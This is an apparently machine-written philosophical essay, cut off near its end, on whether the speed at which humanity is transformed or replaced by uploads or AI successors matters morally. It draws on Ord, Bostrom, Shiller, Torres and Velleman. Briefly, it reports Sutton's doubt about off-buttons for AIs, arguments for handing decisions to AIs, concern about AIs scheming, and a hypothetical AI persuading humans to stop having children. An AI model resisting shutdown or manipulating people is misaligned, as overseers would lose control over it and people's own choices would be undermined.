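# The moral significance of speed in humanity's transformation or replacement

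## What does it mean for humanity to be transformed or replaced slowly or quickly?

People may one day change themselves so much, through genetic enhancement, merger with machines or the copying of minds into computers, that nobody would call the result human. Or artificial minds could take humanity's place. Philosophers, roboticists and AI researchers have long argued about whether either outcome would be good. A narrower question is whether the speed of the change matters morally. This question draws on population ethics (the study of the value of bringing lives into existence), political theory, and what historians and economists know about societies under rapid change.

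Two imagined histories end in worlds that differ only in what their history books record. In both worlds, ten billion digital minds live well on Earth and remember humanity, but no biological humans are left. In the first history, uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer, becomes cheap, and everyone chooses it within ten years. In the second, the change takes ten generations, or about 250 to 300 years. Children receive an implant that their parents lacked, their own children do more of their thinking in implants, and so on until the last children have no biological parts. Nobody kills or forces anyone in either history.

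Someone who judges only by the final world must call these histories equally good. Many people will feel that they differ in value, but it is hard to say why, and the slow one isn't obviously better. If uploading preserves a person, billions of people in the slow history die of old age when a faster change would have saved them.

### The terms

Transformation means that existing people or their descendants change until they are no longer human in today's sense. Replacement means that humans cease to exist, or lose their influence on events, and other beings take their place. A successor is any being, artificial or descended from humans, that comes after humanity. The border between transformation and replacement depends partly on one's theory of personal identity. The ten-year history is a transformation if an uploaded mind is the same person as the original, but a replacement if the upload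 is only a good copy, because then everyone died and copies took their place.

It also matters whether outcomes are judged on a person-affecting or an impersonal view. A person-affecting view counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, while an impersonal view also counts the lives of all who might come to exist. Defenders of the person-affecting view usually argue that nobody wrongs a being by not creating it, since a being who never exists can't miss anything. Critics usually reply that this covers only beings who are never created. Those who are created may be very glad to exist, and it would be odd for that gladness to count for nothing. On an impersonal view, ten billion happy digital minds are a large good that might outweigh the loss of humanity. On a person-affecting view, their happiness gives almost no reason to create them, and what people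 alive today want and suffer weighs heavily.

Which people will live a century from now depends on who meets whom and when, so almost any large policy changes which people will exist. A strict person-affecting view therefore covers all of the ten-year history, which happens to people alive at the start, but only the beginning of the ten-generation one. This has the awkward consequence that slowing a transition can exclude most of it from moral assessment without making it any better for those who live through it. Versions of the view that count people's wishes about what happens after their deaths partly avoid this problem, because a person can want there to be humans in five hundred years.

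### Five things that "slow" can mean

The word "slow" covers at least five different properties of a transition:

- a late start: the first large step lies far in the future;
- a long duration: much time passes between the first large step and the last;
- small steps: each change is minor compared with the state just before it, however quickly the changes follow one another;
- a long overlap: humans and successors live at the same time for a long while;
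- the ability to stop: people can halt the change partway, or turn back.

A hypothetical case shows how much these can differ. Suppose every government bans uploading until 2250. When the ban lapses, the whole population enters a programme that replaces five per cent of each person's brain with electronics every year, and by 2270 no biological neurons remain. Because everyone converts at the same pace, unmodified humans and fully electronic successors never live side by side. A partly converted brain fails within months unless the next replacement follows, so nobody can stop partway.

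A transition could start more than two centuries from now and move by small yearly steps, yet last only twenty years, with no overlap and no way to stop it. Someone who wants laws to have time to catch up will say this is not slow, because twenty years is too short. Someone who fears sudden breaks in identity may be satisfied that it is slow, because each year's change is small. They could argue for a long time without noticing that they are talking about different properties.

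### Moravec's mind children

The best-known early picture of a gentle succession comes from *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He compared the machines of his day to newborns in need of "parental care", and expected them to become as complex as people within a century and later to develop into something beyond anything people know. Moravec argued that humans inherit culture as well as genes, a growing body of knowledge stored in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs human bodies to carry it, but once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it will be able to pass directly from one generation of machines to the next without them. He also described the succession less gently, writing of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

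Five years later, Moravec (1993) gave dates for this process in *The Age of Robots*. He predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, one per decade from 2000 to 2040, with computing power he compared to that of a reptile, a mammal, a primate and a human. The first would run fixed programs, the second would learn from trial and error, the third would rehearse its actions in an internal simulation of the world, and the fourth would reason about that simulation. Each generation's onboard computers would do the kind of work that factory supercomputers had done for the previous generation. By the end, he wrote, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view".

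By the five senses of "slow", this succession is less slow than its reputation suggests. The steps are moderate and humans live alongside the robots throughout, but the whole sequence fits inside one working life, and afterwards the machines' activities keep speeding up. It feels gentle mostly because of the family metaphor. Moravec emphasized that metaphor in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

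Moravec's comparison of machines to children takes several things for granted. Children depend on their parents for many years before taking over, their parents die of other causes, and one family's children do not normally displace everybody else's. The analogy has some force if machines arrive in a similar way, but very little if they arrive in a decade and push aside people who had no part in making them. The analogy therefore depends partly on the speed of the change, although Moravec did not present speed as a premise.

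### Who says that speed makes the difference

Some present-day opponents of AI succession would accept an extremely gradual improvement of humanity, provided that each generation descends from the last and endorses the next, and that at no particular moment does one group push out another. Their model of an acceptable change is the descent of humans from apes. They oppose AI succession because they prefer their own kind, which they compare to the way people prefer their own families. They argue that hardly anyone would agree to have their relatives sterilised so that kinder and cleverer strangers could take their places.

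A good test case for this position is a family that uploads itself into a computer, where its descendants live and evolve so fast that thousands of generations pass in about a year of calendar time. A defender of gradual improvement can accept this as slow, provided that the simulation is faithful and that every intermediate generation lives a full life, valued for itself and not merely as a stage on the way. But the defender is then no longer measuring slowness by calendar time, and must rely on small steps, descent and endorsement instead. Endorsement is also unreliable, because people who have changed a great deal often approve of changes that their earlier selves would have fought.

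Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defends gradual change on different grounds. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post of February 2023, he discusses how the world might adjust to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans, and it planned to release successively more powerful systems so that the world would adjust by increments. Altman argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks first-hand, adapt the economy and write regulation. It also lets society and AI "co-evolve", and lets people work out together what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". He favours slowing down at critical junctures even if the technical safety problems do not require it, because society may need the time.

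This argument is about how humans should live through the arrival of AGI, and it doesn't support replacing them slowly. Its weak point is that OpenAI concedes in the post that it expects the final stages to go quickly, even if the transition starts slowly. Frequent small releases keep each step small but don't ensure that the transition takes a long time, and they may shorten it if each release also speeds up research.

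OpenAI has since come to view AGI as a gradual progression, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes part of the history that accompanies this view. He says the company was already practising step-by-step release with GPT-2, an early language model that it first withheld and then published in stages. Believing that progress is gradual also differs from arguing that it should be kept gradual, and the belief can make the argument seem unnecessary.

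Altman has recently written that OpenAI wants tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* sets this beside his 2017 essay, in which humanity could either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a successful way to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it.) The two statements are more compatible than they first appear, because in both Altman favors avoiding replacement but doesn't rule out transformation.

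### The successionists, and a quarrel over the name

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity. Its most eminent defender is Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. David A. Price interviewed him for a *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton, like Moravec, compared AIs to children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off when it did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he could be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". The writer Daniel Faggella uses the phrase "worthy successor" for a series of interviews about what kind of mind or process should shape the future, which is a more open question than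 whether humans should go. In October 2026, Elon Musk called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes the post and the reaction of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who read it as readiness to replace humans with machines. Musk didn't quite say that, but he did treat being a bootloader as a success, while Altman in 2017 hoped humanity could avoid that role.

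It is unclear how many people think this way. Landymore's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, is a strong claim, and Sutton, for one, stated his opinion openly. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, judged after three weeks in San Francisco that successionism was not a common position there. She much more often met an idea its adherents call handover, in which humans survive in comfort and entrust the direction of their future to an AI. Her evidence comes from conversations, so it shows that the idea circulates but not how widely.

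Handover is a useful case because it falls under the second half of the definition of replacement, in which humans go on living but no longer matter to events. It can also be fast in some of the five senses and slow in others. Teslo quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would consider telling a godlike AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. This enormous step might take an afternoon, but the overlap afterwards could last forever. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into it, and a long overlap after the handover does not settle that question.

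In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel described successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humanity went extinct. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes that definition and objects that it hides a larger group, the many people in Silicon Valley who reject autonomous machines that would displace humanity but want enhanced or uploaded humans to take over. Torres divides the programme into two steps, first creating or becoming a posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. People who accept only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks coexistence is hopeless because unmodified humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

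The objection to the label seems right, because transforming some people can end in the replacement of everyone else, and a word reserved for AI misses that. The prediction is much less secure. It depends on posthumans tolerating only what is useful to them, though even humans today tolerate more than that. It is also used to attribute a pro-extinction outlook to people, many of whom would reject the prediction itself. If it were correct, the overlap between humans and posthumans would be brief, whatever anyone intended.

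### Good in itself, or good for what comes with it

Altman defends gradual change by appealing to learning and regulation, while the gradualists appeal to descent and endorsement. Neither claims that the passing of time is valuable in itself. Slowness is intrinsically good if, of two transitions alike in every other respect, the slower one is better. It is instrumentally good if it matters because of what usually comes with it, such as consent, the absence of violence, and time to learn from mistakes.

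We can test whether slowness matters in itself by separating it from the features that usually accompany it. Suppose that in a ten-year transition every person has thought the matter over, agrees, and may back out until the last day. Now suppose that a regime sterilises a few more families each year for three centuries, until only its machines are left. The second transition is long and gradual, with a long overlap between humans and machines, yet it is plainly far worse than the first. So slowness cannot be what matters most morally. It might still matter to some degree, but showing this would require two transitions that differ only in length. Such pairs are hard to construct, because a longer transition contains more lives and more ordinary deaths.

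Slowness may also matter in an intermediate way, because some goods take time by their nature. Nobody can have a thirty-year friendship in a month, and mourning or trust between peoples may be similar. Such goods require slowness rather than just often occurring with it, though slowness is still not valuable by itself. Even here, the relevant time may be time as the people involved experience it, in which case minds that run faster could have the friendship sooner.

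If slowness is good only as a means to consent, safety and learning, then anyone who can secure these another way has no reason to wait, and people who die during the delay have a strong complaint. If slowness is good in itself, there is a reason to wait even then, and those who defend this view have to say how many of those deaths slowness is worth.

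## Does only the final outcome count?

We have to decide whether the way a transition happens matters at all before we can say how many deaths a slower one would justify. On the endpoint view, it matters little or not at all, because a transition's value lies in the state it leads to. Some philosophers of extinction hold nearly the opposite view, that humanity's disappearance could be bad only because of the way it happens. Many people will think both matter, and they then need a way to weigh one against the other.

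The endpoint view is hard to believe if taken strictly, because it implies that a massacre and a peaceful succession are equally good if they lead to the same world. On a more careful version, everything that happens counts, including the transition, but the transition is so short compared with what follows that it hardly affects the total.

### The area under the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives this version a mathematical form. Let v(t) be the value that humanity produces per year at time t. For a classical utilitarian, this is the happiness in the world at that time minus the suffering. If the present is time 0 and humanity's future ends at time τ, the value of the whole future is

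V = ∫ v(t) dt, taken from 0 to τ,

which is the area under the curve of v. Ord does not discount later value, so a good year counts equally whenever it comes. He assumes that value comes in amounts one can add up, and that every part of it belongs to a particular time, which leaves no room for value in the order of events. He also sets aside parts of morality that aren't about value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules.

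Suppose humanity now produces 1 unit of value a year and its successors will produce 10. Annual value rises in a straight line from 1 to 10, over either 10 years or 500, and then stays at 10 until a fixed date a billion years from now. In the first 500 years, the fast path produces 55 units during the rise and 4,900 after it, for a total of 4,955. The slow path averages 5.5 units a year over the same period and produces 2,750. The two paths are identical after that, so the slow path produces 2,205 fewer units overall.

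The whole future is worth about 10 billion units, so this loss is roughly 0.00002 per cent of it. The slow path is better if it lowers the risk of losing that future by more than about 0.00002 percentage points, or one chance in 4.5 million. This threshold depends heavily on how long the future is. For a future of a million years, which Ord gives as the rough lifespan of a typical species, the slow path must cut the risk by about 0.02 percentage points. For ten thousand years it must cut the risk by 2.2 points, which would be hard to achieve.

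The value of advancing faster depends on whether the end date also moves. Ord distinguishes ends that come from outside, such as the sun burning out, from ends that depend on humanity's own development, such as a dangerous technology that arrives at a certain stage. If the end date is fixed, advancing by a year replaces a year at today's level with a year at the final level, a gain of 9 units in the example. If the end also comes a year earlier, the only change is the loss of a year at today's level, worth 1 unit. In Ord's notation, an advance of δt years is worth about (v_τ − v₀)δt in the first case and −v₀δt in the second, where v₀ is the value per year now and v_τ the value per year at the end.

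By the same reasoning, a long transition differs from a late one. The table compares a ten-year transition that starts now with two transitions that finish in year 500.

| Path | The end date is fixed | The end date moves with the transition |
|---|---|---|
| A 500-year transition that starts now | loses 2,205 units | gains 2,695 units |
| A 490-year wait, then a 10-year transition | loses 4,410 units | gains 490 units |

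If the end date is fixed, waiting loses twice as much value as going slowly, because people on the slow path enjoy part of the improvement earlier. If the end is delayed too, both paths are better than the fast one, because they add years of positive value and take none away later. It isn't obvious which model fits. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* mentions a civilisation that runs out of resources, either because it uses them up too early or because it lasts until the sun burns out. Moving faster might well bring early exhaustion sooner, but it wouldn't change when the sun burns out.

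All the sums in the table are tiny beside 10 billion, so the effect of speed on risk matters far more than the years gained or lost. A slower transition could raise or lower the risk. Suppose that each year of the transition carries a one in ten million chance of catastrophe. Over the extra 490 years this adds up to about 0.005 per cent, an expected loss more than 200 times as large as the loss from the slower climb itself. Ord makes a related point about the moving end: haste could still be worthwhile if it let humanity avoid some of the danger. Someone who adds up value over time should therefore judge slow transitions case by case, according to whether they are safer.

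For the two histories from the opening, this gives an answer few people would reach by intuition. With a fixed end date, the ten-year history is very slightly better than the ten-generation one if digital lives are better than human ones. If digital lives are worse, the ten-generation history is better because it delays the decline, and if they are equally good, neither history is better.

An ugly transition also barely changes the sum. Suppose the ten-year climb is horrific, with value at minus 100 units a year throughout. The total is then 1,055 units lower than in the peaceful version, and a cut in risk of about 0.00001 percentage points would make up for it. Unlike the strict endpoint view, adding up value this way gives the transition some weight, but far less than most people think a decade of mass suffering deserves.

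### Astronomical waste

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) had already reached a similar conclusion by counting lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom estimated that advanced technology could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ per second. At that rate, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century. Every second of delay in settling it therefore loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Even if only biological humans could live there, ten billion around each star, the loss would exceed 10¹³ lives per second.

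Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these figures seem to argue overwhelmingly for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Such a delay would lose a small fraction of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe, which ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripples its prospects, would lose nearly all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

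The ten-generation history takes up to 290 years longer than the ten-year one. At that rate, delaying the settlement of space by the full 290 years would forgo some 3 × 10³⁸ simulated lives, but a reduction in risk of less than 0.00003 percentage points would make up for the loss. The ten-generation history might not delay settlement at all, since the half-converted generations could build spacecraft as well as anyone.

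The argument is weak in practice because nobody can measure a change of 0.00003 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe, or even be sure whether three centuries of gradual change would raise or lower the risk. It shows that a small gain in safety would justify a very long transition, but not that a long transition would make us any safer. People who expect a long transition to bring new dangers can use the same figures to argue for speed.

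Bostrom's conclusion also depends on the impersonal view. He estimated that, on a person-affecting view, sudden extinction would shorten some six billion lives by an average of 40 years, a disaster comparable to poverty or disease. If some of those people might live to benefit from advanced technology, a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first. This gives the person-affecting utilitarian a reason to hurry that the impersonal utilitarian lacks.

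### Shiller's case for stepping aside

So far the calculation has assumed that the successors' lives count toward the area under the curve. That assumption could be wrong, because Ord defines v as the value of humanity. The curve is not meant to measure all the value in the universe, according to a comment, apparently Ord's own, in the forum discussion *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*. If digital successors do not count as humanity, their arrival may bring the curve down to zero, however well they live.

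Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that artificial successors should count, and that humanity should make way for them. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of human ones, including consciousness, but without human failings such as cruelty and unfulfillable desires. He then appeals to his Future Beneficence Principle, under which people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice, even if doing so changes who those generations are.

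He supports this principle by comparing it with one that is easier to accept, that it would be wrong to profit from activities that leave a ruined climate to future people, even if those people would never have existed otherwise. Shiller sees no good way to accept a duty not to make the future worse while denying any reason to make it better. He argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible ones and use land, energy and materials that could support better lives. He concludes that once better artificial lives are possible, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave its resources to them.

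Shiller's case for replacement rests on the final outcome, but he limits how it may happen to protect the interests of living people. He rules out force and suicide. He suggests that artificial children could replace human ones from one generation to the next, or that each human generation could be much smaller than the last, and he expects the last humans to have their artificial offspring for company. His principle applies only when the burden on existing people is low, so it requires a comfortable transition. He allows that the argument may not amount to an obligation and calls replacement the "good and decent thing" to do.

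A critic can accept this reasoning and still doubt its assumptions about the successors. Alexandre Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* responds to a different proposal, by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, to create AI successors in case a catastrophe destroys humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that even a rogue superintelligence might be a tolerable successor. Erler finds this unlikely, because in the standard scenarios such a system is a powerful tool, typically without consciousness, that pursues a badly specified goal. There is little reason to expect a system designed as a tool to have the qualities people would want in a successor.

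He argues that few people would choose to live many extra years in a state like sleepwalking, unaware of everything, even if they wrote novels or played superb chess. A world of unconscious machines would, in his view, have the same defect, even if it made endless progress in science and art. Shiller's argument assumes conscious successors, so the comparison does not refute it, but does show how much depends on that assumption. If there is a one per cent chance that the successors in the earlier example feel nothing and that their world is worth nothing, the expected loss is 100 million units, about 45,000 times the loss from taking 500 years.

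Uncertainty of this kind gives people who care only about outcomes a reason to be patient. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions because they could become wiser and more virtuous than people. He guesses that a good compromise between moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a future nobody steers by any moral view would have less than a tenth of the value of that compromise. If the gaps are that large, spending a century on getting the successors right would sacrifice very little value in comparison.

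Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and wants them to prove themselves on lesser tasks, such as running a company, before they make larger decisions. He says his essay is mainly about whether a handover should happen, not when, and he accepts that it could be gradual. But he is wary of attempts to prevent a handover in the short term, because they make it less likely ever to happen. On a view like his, delay matters little unless it makes the final outcome less likely.

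### The same brain by two routes

The endpoint view has a counterpart in the debate about personal identity. There are two standard ways to imagine uploading. In gradual replacement, tiny devices take over the work of a living brain's neurons a few at a time. In scan-and-copy, technicians preserve the brain, slice it, scan the slices and build an artificial brain from the data. Many people believe that a person could survive gradual replacement but that scan-and-copy would kill them and produce somebody else with their memories.

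Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, deny any such difference. They stipulate that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy produce exactly the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and then link the two through a third procedure, instantaneous replacement. In this procedure, billions of devices enter the brain, each learns to imitate one neuron, and all of them take over at once. Wiley and Koene see no deep difference between this and scan-and-copy, because both destroy the original brain at a single moment and leave the same brain behind, though perhaps in another place. They then vary the speed of replacement inside the head from instantaneous to slow, and conclude that either all three procedures preserve the person or none does.

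If this argument is right, a slow procedure is no safer than a fast one, but that might be because both are fatal. So the argument doesn't settle whether the ten-year history is a transformation or a replacement.

Wiley and Koene cite the philosopher David Chalmers among those who look more favourably on gradual replacement. The argument for it is that replacing one neuron with a device that does the same job leaves almost the whole brain as it was, still working and presumably still conscious. It would be odd if that one swap ended a person's life, and equally odd if the next one did. If every neuron is replaced this way, the person ends up with a fully electronic brain without having died at any step. Scan-and-copy has no such series of steps, since one brain stops and another starts.

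Survival is a relation between a later person and an earlier one, so it could depend on what happened in between, even if both routes end in the same brain. If a jeweller melts down a widow's wedding ring and makes a perfect replica, she does not have her old ring back. Wiley and Koene have a better argument, based on the range of possible speeds. Anyone who thinks that people survive slow replacement but not instantaneous replacement seems to have to say how slow is slow enough, and any particular figure would look arbitrary.

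But two cases can differ without a sharp line between them, as childhood and adulthood do. The gradualist's argument has a similar weakness, because many harmless steps can add up to a large change. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined a spectrum of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's cells. According to Wiley and Koene, he concluded that whether the original person survives in the middle cases is an empty question, with no further fact to discover.

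Parfit's account of psychological continuity relies on chains of overlapping connections. An old man may remember nothing of his childhood, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being ten. This supports the common argument for gradual uploading only in some cases. If a scan produces a mind with all of yesterday's memories, beliefs and plans, that mind is already strongly connected to yesterday's person, and a slower procedure adds no further link. Speed could matter a good deal when the change alters the mind itself, so that the final being shares few beliefs or attachments with the original. Someone who changed that much overnight would have almost no connection to the person of the day before, while the same change over forty years could preserve a strong connection from each year to the next.

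This is a reason to go slowly, but only within a single life. In the ten-generation history, nobody lives through the whole change, so no chain of memory connects the first humans to the last successors. The programme that converts five per cent of each brain a year would be a far better example of gradual uploading, and it takes twenty years. Worries about identity can therefore be a reason to spend decades on a transition, but not centuries.

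### When only the way there counts

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as philosophers separate dying from being dead. On what Torres calls the equivalence view, extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct. On this view, extinction through mass killing would be terrible because of the suffering and early deaths. The absence of humans afterwards would not make it worse, since nobody would remain to be harmed.

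As a test case, Torres imagines an AI that persuades everyone, by honest and good arguments, not to have children, so that the last human dies of old age about 120 years later. An equivalence theorist finds nothing bad in this. For the same theorist, how bad a violent end is depends on how much its victims suffer and how many years of life they lose. People disagree about an instant, painless end that nobody foresees, because followers of Epicurus hold that death does not harm the person who dies, and most other people think it does.

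More than one moral theory supports this view. Jan Narveson, a person-affecting utilitarian, thought that people have no duty to keep humanity going if they all freely choose to have no children. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody has grounds to reject a rule allowing extinction if the rule does nothing to current people against their will.

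An equivalence theorist has no reason to value a long transition in itself, since the 120 years in the example are just the time the youngest people need to live out their lives. There may still be an indirect reason to go slowly. Torres argues that the last generations could suffer in ways that people in other disasters do not, because they would know that nothing would follow them. For that reason, the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it is generally wrong to have children, considered whether a phased extinction might justify creating some new people to spare the last ones misery. Successors could also ease this distress if the last humans saw them as heirs, though they might make it worse if people felt pushed aside.

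In the ten-generation history, people choose their implants and their children's, live normal lives and die at the usual age. It is fairly clear that nothing about this process is especially bad, unless one counts every death from old age as a harm that uploading could have prevented. How bad the ten-year history is depends again on whether uploads are the same people as the originals. If they are, nobody dies, and this history may be the better of the two. If they aren't, billions of people lose decades of life through a mistake, and their having agreed to the procedure makes that only a little better.

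The equivalence view has difficulty with pairs of histories that share the same process but end differently. In one, humanity fades out voluntarily over 120 years and leaves a thriving civilisation of happy artificial minds. In the other, it fades out in the same way and leaves an empty planet. On this view, neither extinction is bad. An equivalence theorist can still call the happy minds good, or object to creating miserable ones, but is then counting something other than the process of extinction.

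### Counting both

Torres uses the term "further-loss views" for views on which both the process of going extinct and the state that follows can be bad. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. Parfit argued that everyone dying is worse than 99 per cent of people dying by a far larger margin than 99 per cent dying is worse than peace, because only the death of everyone destroys the whole future.

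Whether replacement involves a further loss depends on what "extinction" means. Torres, writing in Salon (2023), distinguished terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Replacement would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Torres points out that by this definition, an AI that killed everyone and took their place would not have caused human extinction. Two people who agree that extinction would be a tragedy can therefore disagree about replacement, because they may define extinction differently.

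Some theorists believe that humanity has value in itself, beyond the welfare of the people in it. If so, something is lost however happy humanity's successors are, and the ten-generation history has a modest advantage, because humans or partly human people exist for a few more centuries. James Fanciullo, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, argues against such additional values and holds that only the welfare of future lives gives us reasons to prevent extinction. If he is right, successors who live well enough could make up for the whole loss.

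Combining the two concerns is harder. If everything goes into one sum, a long future outweighs the transition, as it did with the decade of horror. We can avoid this by ruling out certain acts, such as force and killing, however good the endpoint, and comparing outcomes only among the histories that respect those limits. Shiller's refusal to force replacement on anyone works in roughly this way.

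Limits of this kind explain why a massacre is wrong even if it leads to paradise. But neither of the two opening histories violates them, and the outcomes hardly differ. If uploading preserves people, anyone who still prefers the slow history has to think that the centuries of transition themselves make it better, perhaps because of the order in which good and bad things happen, which the area under Ord's curve does not measure.

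## Can a gradual history be better than an abrupt one that contains the same goods?

Adding up value over time ignores the order in which better and worse periods come. Many people think this order matters to how well a single life goes. In *The Shape of History*, Masny asks whether it also matters to the history of humanity. Masny finds one answer in the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that improvement is good in itself and called this good *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress.

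The best-known argument about order, from Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991), compares two lives stipulated to contain the same total of momentary well-being, which is how well a person is doing at each moment. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and declines into a miserable old age. Velleman thinks most people would still call the first life better.

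He also points out that if a life's value were simply the sum of its well-being over time, every happy year of childhood would raise the lowest value the whole life could end up with. People don't read the opening chapters of a biography that way.

### Three histories with the same sum

Suppose a history has five periods of equal length, each with a number for its value. A steady rise runs 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, a steady fall runs 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, and a late jump runs 2, 2, 2, 12, 12. All three sum to 30, so someone who ranks histories only by their totals must rank them equally. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin on how small a difference would break such a tie. If the steady fall ended at 3 instead of 2, the same person would have to rank it best.

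A theory can make the order of goods matter in two simple ways. Michael Slote, who started the recent debate about the shape of a life, thought that goods count for more when they come late. Others, including Brentano and Frances Kamm, think that improvement has value of its own. The table applies both ideas, using weights rising from 1 to 5 across the five periods to illustrate Slote's.

| | Steady rise | Steady fall | Late jump |
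|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Sum with later periods weighted more | 110 | 70 | 120 |
| Last period minus first | +8 | −8 | +10 |
| Number of improvements | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The steady fall ranks last under every method except plain adding, but the steady rise ranks first only when we count the improvements. The weights of 1 to 5 are arbitrary, but any weights that grow with time give the same order, because the late jump moves value from the second and third periods to the fourth and fifth, compared with the steady rise.

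The late jump also ends at a higher level, which may make the comparison seem unfair. A history of 2, 2, 6, 10, 10 removes that advantage, since it and the steady rise both go from 2 to 10 and sum to 30. To prefer the steady rise, one has to believe that several small improvements are worth more than fewer, larger ones with the same total.

That view is possible, but the value it assigns to a history depends on how finely we divide time. Suppose each improvement adds a bonus equal to its square root. The steady rise has four gains of 2 and earns a bonus of about 5.7, while the history with two gains of 4 earns only 4. If we describe the same steady rise as 400 tiny steps instead of four, its bonus becomes about 57, nearly twice the value of everything else in the history, although nothing in the history has changed. So the love of improvement gives no good reason to prefer a gradual history,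 and Slote's preference for late goods favours the jump.

### Meaning and achievement

Velleman agrees that order can matter but doubts that timing explains why. He imagines asking a politician who knows nothing else about his life whether he would rather have his ten successful years in his thirties or his fifties. The politician would probably not care, but he would care a great deal if he learned that the later success came at the end of a long climb and the earlier one came just before a sudden fall.

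According to Velleman, later events change the meaning of earlier ones. Ten unhappy years of marriage may end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or the couple may work through their troubles and be happy together. Day by day, the two lives can be equally good, but if the couple stays together, their later happiness is built on the bad years. Similarly, an election victory can reward a politician's years of toil, while a lottery win that lets him retire young makes them superfluous.

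No formula based on the numbers alone can capture this, so on Velleman's view we cannot rank the three sequences until we know what happened in them. The late jump might be the best if people in the three poor periods were working towards what finally succeeded, but it would be less good if a lucky find made all their work pointless. Likewise, the ten-year history from the opening would be a better story than the ten-generation one if it was the culmination of centuries of neuroscience by people who hoped for this, and the slower change was an unintended drift in which parents bought implants because the neighbours had them.

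A third explanation appeals to achievement. Masny reports Antti Kauppinen's version, in which events gain value for a person when they contribute to deserved success in pursuing worthwhile goals. Masny notes that Dorsey suggests something similar. Effort has to come before success, so lives of achievement tend to get better over time.

Dorsey argues that the best explanation of why a life's shape matters need not conflict with adding up the value of its parts. If later success makes the years of effort more valuable, we can count the extra value in those years before adding. The rising and falling lives would then not have equal sums after all. Velleman would object, because he thinks that how well someone was doing at twenty cannot depend on what happens at fifty.

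The appeal to achievement can support either a slow or a fast transition. Training an apprentice or restoring a forest could lose its point halfway through if the world changed within ten years. But in a slow transition people would die with their work unfinished, as they always have, while a fast one would let them continue it if uploading preserves people.

### The case for adding up

Those who think a life's value is the sum of the goods in it can explain the appeal of a rising life without giving the life's shape any value of its own. People whose lives get worse mourn what they lost, so a falling life usually contains extra unhappiness. Dorsey cites Fred Feldman's defence of hedonism for this explanation, and tests it by comparing O. J. Simpson, the football star whose murder trial ruined his reputation, with an invented "J. O. Nospmis", who goes from prison to a celebrated coaching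 career. Dorsey says Nospmis's life would have something good that Simpson's lacks, even if Simpson never thought about his fall.

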